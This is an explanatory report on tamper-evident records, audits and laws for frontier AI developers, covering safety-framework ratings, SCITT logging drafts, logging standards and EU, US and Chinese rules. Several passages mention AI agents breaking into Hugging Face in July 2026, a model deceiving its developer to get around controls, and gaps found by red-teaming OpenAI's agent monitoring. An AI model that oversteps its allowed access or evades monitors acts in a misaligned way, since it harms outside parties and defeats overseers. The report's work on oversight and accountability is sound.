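| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
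| Meta | 0% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 0% | 75% |

The zeros in the fourth column are the most worrying result. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. If a company can suppress a bad report, even a perfect log of the published reports will be misleading.

xAI earned 75% for disclosure partly by naming the risks its framework covers, which is much less than publishing its reasons for a release. The ratings also measure promises rather than practice, so a company that scored zero could audit itself thoroughly without mentioning it, and one with a high score might not do what it promised. The passages quoted from Anthropic's policy predate the policy's February 2026 rewrite, and other companies may have revised their frameworks too.

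OpenAI's framework describes the clearest paper trail for a release decision. Staff record test results in a Capabilities Report and planned protections in a Safeguards Report, then send both to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead. An auditor could compare these documents, though OpenAI's framework received no credit for internal audit.

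Microsoft names senior executives who are responsible for risk decisions and promises to review its framework every six months. The framework is also subject to the company's independent internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only paperwork. Meta says that a leadership team makes decisions and that it may use outside experts, but it doesn't commit to an audit. None of the audit promises that Stelling and colleagues discuss mentions hashes, outside timestamps or a minimum period for keeping records.

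Two companies changed their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions, much as a CT monitor compares tree heads. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it had removed that commitment and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "we may notify". Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversaw its framework with "appropriate governance function". It had also written that its safety arguments "will be updated" after further testing, but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

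Stelling and colleagues found no change log or clear justification for these revisions. The companies may have had good reasons, and their internal practice may not have changed, but without an explanation outsiders can't tell whether a company learned something or weakened its commitment. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it dropped a much bigger commitment, to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. But it publicly explained the change at length, so critics could at least dispute its reasoning.

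### What an internal auditor would add

A company's internal auditors are supposed to check whether it does what it promised. They report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine, and in principle they can see everything. Banks and listed companies have had internal audit departments for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes what such a department would do at an AI developer.

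Auditors could examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Testing a model's dangerous abilities gives the most direct evidence of risk, but it needs scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways to misuse the model. Reviewing decisions is cheaper, and the findings stay current longer. Auditors read minutes, interview staff and check whether the right people approved a release with the right information. Such a review can still miss a technical failure. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it hadn't fixed known flaws that attackers then exploited.

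The system audits matter most for record-keeping because they test whether logs capture what they should. An auditor with access to the live systems can perform an action and check whether the logs recorded it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that it had found gaps of this kind in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI has since written in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

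Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year, which is slow for a developer that may release several models in that time. The paper suggests keeping the yearly cycle for governance and stable systems but auditing the riskiest areas every three or six months, especially after an incident. If a team released a model without the required safety approval, auditors could do a narrower review within six to eight weeks. Software could also check some records continuously, and Anthropic's planned central records would suit this well if auditors had their own access to them.

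The choice of auditor involves a trade-off between secrecy and independence. Employees can work with secret material inside the company's own security, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must share sensitive information with it, and the firm may not understand the technology. The paper favours a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This could limit the specialists' access to the evidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence.

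The design draws on other industries and is untested at a frontier developer. It also leaves auditors dependent on records that others in the company can edit, unless someone protects those records. Giving the chief auditor a daily hash of the safety log would guard against a dishonest administrator. It would protect less against senior managers who could pressure the auditor, so one of the outside specialists should also hold a copy of each hash.

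## Draft technical standards for logging AI statements

A company's auditors, customers and regulators can check the same log only if their software can read its entries. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the CT specifications, has standardised a format called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). A SCITT log can hold any signed statement, such as a test result or the approval of a release, whereas CT logs hold only certificates.

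The IETF published the design in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues). It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, and has the consensus of the IETF community. CT's 2013 specification was only experimental. A companion document on how programs submit statements has been approved and awaits publication.

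### How a statement gets its receipt

Suppose an outside auditor has examined a model and approves its release to at most 5% of users. Under SCITT, the approval would go through these steps:

1. The auditor, called the issuer, signs the statement. An envelope around it names the issuer and the subject, which here is the model.
2. The auditor sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which runs the log.
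3. The service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts.
4. If the statement passes, the service adds it to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
5. The auditor attaches the receipt to the statement. A cloud company can then check both before it runs the model, without contacting the service.

A SCITT service must add an entry to its log before it returns the receipt, whereas a CT log returns only a promise to add it. The issuer may have to wait, but the delay hardly matters for a release decision. The example receipt in RFC 9943 comes from a log with eight entries and contains three hashes, like the inclusion proof for the eight-entry tree in CT.

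The service must also record its registration policy in the log and apply the latest version. The operator can change the policy at any time, but auditors must be able to repeat the checks that applied to each entry, so they could find out if the operator waived a rule for a favoured customer. However, the policy may be very loose, and the service doesn't have to read the statements. Issuers can encrypt them or submit only hashes, so that the service checks who signed a statement but not its contents.

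Different issuers can make conflicting statements about the same model. A developer might register a statement that the model passed a test, while an outside researcher registers one saying it failed. Readers would have to decide whom to believe. An issuer corrects a statement by adding a new one with the same subject.

### What SCITT keeps from CT

| Feature of CT | In RFC 9943 |
|---|---|
| Append-only with proofs | Mostly kept, with inclusion proofs compulsory and consistency proofs optional |
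| Readable by anyone | No longer guaranteed, since the operator can restrict access |
| Signed receipt before use | Kept and strengthened, but users of a statement decide whether to insist on it |
| Relying software refuses what is not logged | Recommended, but left to users of the statements |
| Monitors with their own reason to look | An auditor's role, with no one assigned to it |
| Several independent logs or witnesses | Allowed but not required |

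The first two features depend on each other. Without consistency proofs, outsiders must compare the whole log with an earlier copy to check whether an entry has been removed, and the operator may not let them download the log.

If a service's signing key is stolen, RFC 9943 also lets the service roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This is a reasonable way to recover, but a dishonest operator could falsely claim a theft to remove an awkward entry. Anyone who held the old receipt could still show that the entry had existed.

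On the fourth feature, Birkholz and colleagues stress the importance of not accepting statements without a receipt from a trusted service. They also warn that issuers may register only some of their statements, which allows the same selective reporting as in evaluations.

### Recording what an AI system refuses

When an AI system refuses a request, outsiders usually have no record they can examine. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) defines SCITT log entries that would provide such a record. Kamimura, of the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, published the first draft in January 2026 and version 04 on October 24.

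The motive was an incident that January involving Grok, xAI's AI system. An early version, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (Kamimura, 2026), reports that Grok produced about 4.4 million images in nine days. Outside analysis indicated that at least 41% were sexualised and 2% depicted minors. xAI said its moderation was working, but Kamimura argues that nobody outside the company could verify this. The images were already strong evidence that moderation had failed, but a complete log of refusals could have shown how often it had worked.

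Under the draft, the system logs an attempt as soon as a request arrives, before any safety check begins. The entry contains the time, the kind of input and a hash of the prompt. The system then logs one of three outcomes, which names the attempt it belongs to: it refused the request, generated the content or hit an error. Every logged attempt must have exactly one outcome, so

```
attempts = refusals + generations + errors
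```

An auditor has to match each outcome to its attempt, not just compare totals, because the totals would still be equal if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none. The transparency service doesn't do this matching.

Logging the attempt first makes it harder to hide an embarrassing result. If the system logged a request only after answering it, the company could leave out any request that its safety check had wrongly let through. If the attempt is already in the log, a missing outcome is visible.

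The draft forbids storing prompts, so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful material, and uses hashes instead. But anyone can guess a common prompt and compare hashes. The prompt hash in the draft's example, for instance, is the hash of "Hello World!". Kamimura suggests limiting access to the log and how long companies keep it, which would protect users but also keep out public readers. Adding a random salt, as with the twelve hashed evaluation plans, would prevent guessing without closing the log.

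Kamimura is the draft's only author, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Version 04 lists no implementations by anyone else. VeritasChain has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence.

The claims have become more modest over the year. In January, Kamimura defined Bronze, Silver and Gold levels and said that EU law required Gold for very large platforms. Version 04 has no such levels and warns that following its advice doesn't establish compliance with any regulation.

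### Ten missing requests

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests and logs 990 of them, each with one outcome:

| Outcome | What happened | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50 | 50 |
| Generated | 940 | 930 |
| Error | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 990 |

An auditor adds 50, 930 and 10, gets 990, and finds that every logged attempt has an outcome, so the log satisfies the rule. The log has no record of the ten missing requests, which may have produced the ten worst images of the day. Leaving them out raises the refusal rate only from 5.0% to 5.1%, which is too small a change to reveal the omission.

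Kamimura acknowledges that a system that "bypasses logging entirely cannot be detected by this mechanism alone". The rule also doesn't reveal whether a company has later removed an attempt together with its outcome, because both sides of the equation fall by one. The transparency service's log would expose that removal only if the company had already registered the pair. In the simplest arrangement Kamimura describes, a company registers its entries once a day, so it would have up to a day to discard any entries it chose.

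Kamimura mentions trusted execution environments as a possible remedy but notes that they don't by themselves show that every request was logged. A company could run a protected server that logs everything but send the ten requests to an ordinary one.

### Three ways to find them

Someone else, such as a network company that carries the traffic, could count the requests. If the company reported 1,000 for the day, its count would reveal that ten were missing but not which ones. This method works less well as the service grows, because dropped connections and repeated requests might make the two counts differ by 0.1% even if both parties are honest. With 1,000 requests that is a difference of one, so a gap of ten stands out, but with ten million it is 10,000, and nobody would notice another ten. The company might be unable to count requests at all if many of them share one encrypted connection.

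Sequence numbers would let an auditor spot a missing entry in a log of any size. An outside service would number each request before the AI system accepted it, and the log would have to account for every number. If the service issued numbers 1 to 1,000 and the log did not account for 417, the auditor would see the gap. The numbers have to come from outside because a company that issued its own could log only 990 of the 1,000 requests and number those 1 to 990, leaving no gap.

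This still requires a way to stop the system from answering requests that have no number. The company controls its servers, so the check would have to be in the user's software, much as Apple's phones won't send a request to servers whose software isn't in the log. Some gaps would also be accidental, such as when a phone obtained a number and then lost its connection. A company could blame its deliberate gaps on such failures unless phones reported the numbers they hadn't used.

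Users could also hold the evidence. If the system had to return a signed receipt for each attempt before it answered, any user could later look for the entry. A receipt without a matching entry would prove the omission. Suppose 1% of users check, and the ten missing requests came from ten different people. The chance that at least one of them checks is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

or about 10%. If 10% of users check, it rises to 65%, and if the software checks automatically, the company could hardly omit any request for which it had issued a receipt. Large-scale omission is much easier to catch. With 10,000 missing requests, even checks by 1% of users would almost certainly find one.

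The January version included a receipt only for users whose requests the system had refused, and version 04 no longer defines it. Such receipts wouldn't have helped here because the ten missing requests all succeeded. The users also had little reason to complain, since they got the images they wanted. Domain owners monitor CT logs because they are the likely victims, but the victim of a sexualised image is the person it depicts, who made no request and so has no receipt.

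A regulator or outside tester could take the victim's place by sending prohibited requests from ordinary accounts and checking whether they appear in the log. If the company left out half of such requests at random, the chance that ten test requests would all appear is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Without receipts, testers could still search for the hashes of their prompts, but the company could deny having received the prompts. Of the three remedies, receipts combined with test requests look the most practical, as long as the company can't recognise the testers.

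### Receipts for Article 50 and for agents

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated content. Dawkins (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Receipts*, defines three kinds of log entry as evidence that a company did so:

- For generated content, the entry names the AI system and the company responsible and contains a hash of the content.
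- For text that a person has reviewed, which can be exempt from disclosure, it gives the reviewer's role, the type of review and a hash of the revised text.
- For a chatbot session, it gives the time and a hash of the notice that told the user about the AI.

In the review entry, if a company claims a substantial edit, the hash of the revised text must differ from that of the original. This would catch an editor who changed nothing, but changing a single comma would pass. The chatbot entry contains only the company's own claim that the notice appeared.

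An ordinary hash also stops matching an image once someone compresses it. Dawkins offers an optional perceptual hash, which stays similar when the picture looks similar. Even so, a missing entry doesn't show that an image is real, because its maker may never have registered it.

Dawkins writes that the draft's default marker satisfies the Act's requirement for machine-readable marking, though regulators and courts may interpret the law differently. The draft's first version, from May 2026, was due to expire on November 25, and no newer version had appeared by late November.

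Many of the other drafts concern AI agents. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes that the company operating an agent sign a record of each important action and that an independent "Evidence Custodian" run the log. This would address the main weakness of the prototypes whose operators hold the only copy of the log. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes tamper-evident receipts for agents' actions. PRML, the little-used preregistration format, has had its own SCITT draft since September.

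The IETF working group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, listed 39 related drafts in late November 2026, up from 14 in July. The increase is weak evidence of adoption, because anyone can post an Internet-Draft without the IETF's approval. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and each carries a notice that others should cite it only as "work in progress". The working group has not adopted any of the 39, and one is a two-page notice that its author has discontinued the project.

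The growth shows that many people want a common record for AI agents, but it could also leave companies with several incompatible ones. Kamimura's draft and another both cover agents' refused actions, but Kamimura defines no way to translate between the two. Even an approved standard needs someone to require it, as Chrome did with CT.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart

Companies that sell AI systems in Europe have a stronger reason to follow a different pair of standards. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international bodies ISO and IEC write the technical specification for logging, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC connect it to the AI Act.

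National standards bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, between November 2025 and February 2026, and it had reached the final-draft stage by June. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project entry from the German standards body, already lists it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests publication this year. A European project's listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC), still describes it as a final draft.

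ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version put to that vote, groups the events that can trigger a log entry under three headings:

| Source of the event | Examples |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended range, gradual changes in the model's performance |
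| Human oversight | Interventions by the people controlling the system |

The company decides which events to log based on their risk, and must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also state what happens if the log runs out of memory. An auditor can compare the log with this documentation. If the criteria require the system to record every user request, for example, the auditor can send some requests and check that they appear in the log. But a company can also adopt narrow criteria and meet them fully.

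The draft's general requirements make tamper evidence optional. In such standards, "shall" introduces a requirement and "can" only a possibility. The company "shall" identify its requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality, while logging "can" include checks that nobody has tampered with the data. A company might decide that passwords and restricted access are enough, which wouldn't stop its own administrators from altering the logs. A later clause covers access to the logs by users, providers and third parties. This would help outsiders read the entries but wouldn't in itself show that the entries were the original ones.

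The European counterpart, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment on May 28, 2026. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements and adds others based on the possible harm. For example, if a harm would be irreversible, the company must keep its logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause, which for many harms could take longer than any fixed period.

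CEN also defines traceability under the AI Act. An authority or the system's provider should be able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, and verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft has a clause on log protection, but it defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which doesn't cover whether an outsider can detect a change.

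A company could use a SCITT log to protect the records that these standards call for. It would have to choose an outside operator and decide which entries to register, because the definitions and general logging principles in CEN's draft do not specify either. CEN plans to publish the final standard on May 30, 2027.

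## Laws and bills on AI records, registration and audit

Chrome forces certificate authorities to use transparency logs, but no major government has passed a law that would force AI developers to do the same. Lawmakers in the European Union, three American states and China have instead required developers to keep certain documents, file others with a government office and publish summaries. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. How well these duties protect a record depends largely on who holds the copies and what consequences a company faces for losing one.

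### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A high-risk system does a sensitive task, such as ranking job applicants or assessing travellers at a border, and the AI inside it can be simple. Models like Claude and GPT fall under the general-purpose rules.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, but mostly leaves the choice of events to the provider. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, however, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. A rejected job applicant who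 sues in the eighth month could therefore find that the logs have been lawfully deleted. Neither article requires changes to the logs to be detectable.

Under Articles 49 and 71 of the EU AI Act, a provider must register a high-risk system in an EU database before selling it. The entry gives the system's intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. Anyone can read most entries, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. Providers write and update their own entries. The Act doesn't require the European Commission, which runs the database, to publish earlier versions, so a reader needs an old copy to see what an entry used to contain.

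These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

The rules for frontier models started earlier, in August 2025. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations in training, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk. Developers can meet their other duties by following a Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. Enforcement began in August 2026,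 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, containing its risk assessment and the reasons for releasing it. The public gets at most a summary. Developers have to keep their model documentation, including earlier versions, for ten years after release, compared with six months for high-risk logs. Under the Code, they should also keep it "protected from unintended alterations". That covers accidents such as an employee's mistake or a failing disk, but not a company deliberately rewriting its own documents.

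The Code is more detailed about incident reporting. According to Kodama and Chen, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must describe the chain of events and its root cause, and the developer must keep the documentation for at least five years. Reconstructing a chain of events requires decent logs, so this duty gives companies a practical reason to keep them.

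Signatories to the Code also have to bring in independent evaluators for a new model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one. Evaluators know the results of the tests they ran, so they can contradict a developer that later misreports them. The Code provides no such check on tests that the developer runs alone.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its record-keeping duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

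A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. This is an improvement on 2025, when xAI and Google DeepMind weakened theirs without a change log or a clear justification. But the law doesn't require developers to keep the old version online, so readers still need their own copies of it to judge whether the justification describes the change fairly.

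With each new model, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. Incident reports and these confidential summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

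The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act follows California's wording closely but is stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any change to the quarterly schedule.

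RAISE also creates a small registry. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes, and the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. This registry is much narrower than the model registries that academics proposed, and it contains nothing about training or tests. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

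Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). New York's final law does not require audits. Lawmakers had replaced much of its earlier text with wording similar to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

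The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the disclosure statement starting in 2027, with yearly renewal, and the framework and audit starting in 2028. It also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then compare successive versions of a summary if someone had saved them.

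The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and whatever else is reasonably necessary. The audit report covers whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it and keep the full one for as long as the model is deployed plus five years.

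The developer may be the only one with the full report. It may forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove materials, and the state receives the redacted version. If a manager softened a finding in the third year, the auditor might have little besides memory to contradict it. A digital signature would expose the change, because the developer couldn't sign the new text with the auditor's key, but the Act doesn't specify what kind of signature it requires. The attorney general could also hold a salted hash of the full report to check for changes.

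### A waived test under the state laws

In the earlier example, the developer's head of safety waived 90 of 150 cyberattack tasks on condition that the model went to at most 5% of users, but the developer released it to everyone nine days later. If the developer's published framework requires the complete test, the release violates the framework. The state's attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million under any of the three laws.

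But none of the laws requires the developer to keep the waiver. The five-year rule covers only information that a developer has removed from a published document, and this waiver was never in one. So, at least until an investigation began, the developer could legally delete the best evidence of a breach that a state could fine it for.

An Illinois auditor would have a better chance of finding out, because the report has to explain any material deviation and the auditor can ask for internal records. But the audit is yearly, so the auditor may not open the log until many months after the release, and will see it as it stands on that day.

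The penalty clauses have a similar gap, because they don't list losing or altering a retained record. They cover a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. In Illinois, they also cover a developer that skips the audit. A court might decide that a redacted report doesn't comply with the law if the developer has thrown away the original, but someone would have to make that argument.

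The state penalties are also small. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. By comparison, a developer with a turnover of $10 billion could face a European fine of $300 million.

A stronger California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available plus five years. The attorney general could have inspected it. This would have created an audit trail for one important document, though not a tamper-evident one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Illinois has since adopted the same retention period for audit reports, but not the requirement to record revision dates.

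### SB 53 in its first year

Someone has to notice when a record is missing or false. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Of these, whistleblowers are the most like CT's monitors. The law protects employees who assess or manage risks if they report a violation, and they may know that a test took place even if no record of it remains. But unlike a domain owner, an employee who reports a missing record has little to gain and may damage their career despite the legal protection.

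Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on November 10. They describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that later laws can use, and call it a critical first step. A year after it passed, they still consider some basic questions open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

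These are judgements about the law's design more than measurements of how companies behave under it. The state's first report on incidents isn't due until January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymised totals. Some contributors have moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings, and Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry, is at Anthropic.

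The first big test of incident reporting went badly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. Three of the four kinds of incident in California's law involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

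Even a perfect log of reportable incidents would therefore have omitted one of the year's most serious incidents. OpenAI did notify the EU, but GovAI points out that European rules don't require an independent investigation either. The public learned of this and similar incidents from company disclosures, independent researchers, government evaluators and the firms the agents attacked.

### Registering the auditors

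Two more laws from 2026 cover the auditors who would check the records. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. A companion law, SB 813, calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study whether to license them.

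California's registry of auditors works much like a browser's list of trusted certificate authorities. Those lists included DigiNotar when attackers used it to issue fraudulent certificates in 2011. A customer could use the registry to check who is allowed to audit, but nobody will detect a careless audit unless someone other than the auditor can examine the evidence.

### Washington's order, accord and bills

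The United States briefly had a federal filing duty. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, told companies to report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The reports were to cover training plans, the protection of the weights and safety test results. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He could do so without a legislative vote, whereas California's legislature would have to vote to repeal SB 53.

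The present federal arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). A company that misses the deadline breaks no law. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after the deadline, on January 31, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

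Members of Congress have three main bills, none of them law as of December 4:

- The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan House bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among its requirements, which grow with the size of the developer. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.
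- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

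The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would matter most for record-keeping. If every release needed approval, the government would have a dated file on each one, and a developer couldn't release a model without a record of it. This is similar to Chrome's rejection of unlogged certificates, except that an official would enforce the rule instead of a browser. An evaluator working inside the company could see tests as they happen, including unregistered ones that the developer would rather not report.

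A government that approves releases also needs to record its decisions. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on criteria it hasn't specified. Without a public record of such decisions and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat developers alike.

ARI proposes that the regulator publish every developer's framework in a catalogue. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and report any material change within four business days. Government examiners would check the companies, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks. ARI notes that these examinations can reveal that a developer never ran an evaluation, which testing the model would not. It proposes government examiners because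 it thinks there is not yet a healthy market of independent verifiers. If it is right, Illinois may have trouble finding competent auditors by 2028.

Illinois requires auditors to check only whether a developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a company that documents its compliance with a weak framework would pass. ARI wants only the government to judge whether a framework is adequate.

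Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. Politico also obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, so a developer could hire one whom no public body had vetted. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

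### China's filing system

China has run a registry of recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Companies whose algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. They submit the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment of its safety and a text for publication. The public site shows a filing number, the company, the product and a short account of how the algorithm works and what it is for, but not the self-assessment, which only the regulator receives.

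In August 2023, the government added rules for generative AI. Public generative AI services need a security assessment as well as a filing, and in practice the process works much like a licence. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and it has kept growing. The older registry of algorithms has thousands of entries.

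The system also has a version of CT's fourth feature. Rules from 2023 on synthetic media require app stores to check an app's assessment and filing before offering it. Apps built on someone else's registered model must display that model's name and filing number. A small number of app stores can enforce these requirements, whereas the weak point of the American registry proposals was that they relied on every customer knowing the law.

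China's algorithm registry is weaker as a record, because the regulator alone runs it and publishes no proofs that entries have stayed the same. A company that closes a service has to cancel its filing, so the registry lists current services and isn't guaranteed to keep a permanent history. The assessment also largely checks whether the service produces content that the state forbids, so an entry is poor evidence about the risks that frontier safety frameworks address. A company that doesn't file its algorithm risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), but losing access to the app stores would hurt it far more.

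### No proofs in any of them

| Law or code | Record | How long | Who can read it | Must changes be detectable? | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk logs | Automatic event logs | At least six months | Provider, user company, authorities on request | No | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, database | Entry for each high-risk system | No period set | Anyone, apart from police, migration and border entries | No | The same |
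| EU Code of Practice | Model reports, documentation, incident reports | Ten years for documentation, five for incidents | AI Office, with some summaries for the public | No, only protection from unintended changes | The same, under the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Framework, model reports, incidents, summaries on internal use | Five years for redacted information | Public for the first two, the state for the rest | No | $1 million per violation |
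| New York, RAISE | As in California, plus a company disclosure statement | Five years for redacted information | As in California, plus a public list of filers | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report | Audit report while the model is deployed plus five years | Redacted audit report public, full one with the developer | No, though the lead auditor signs | $1 million, then $3 million |
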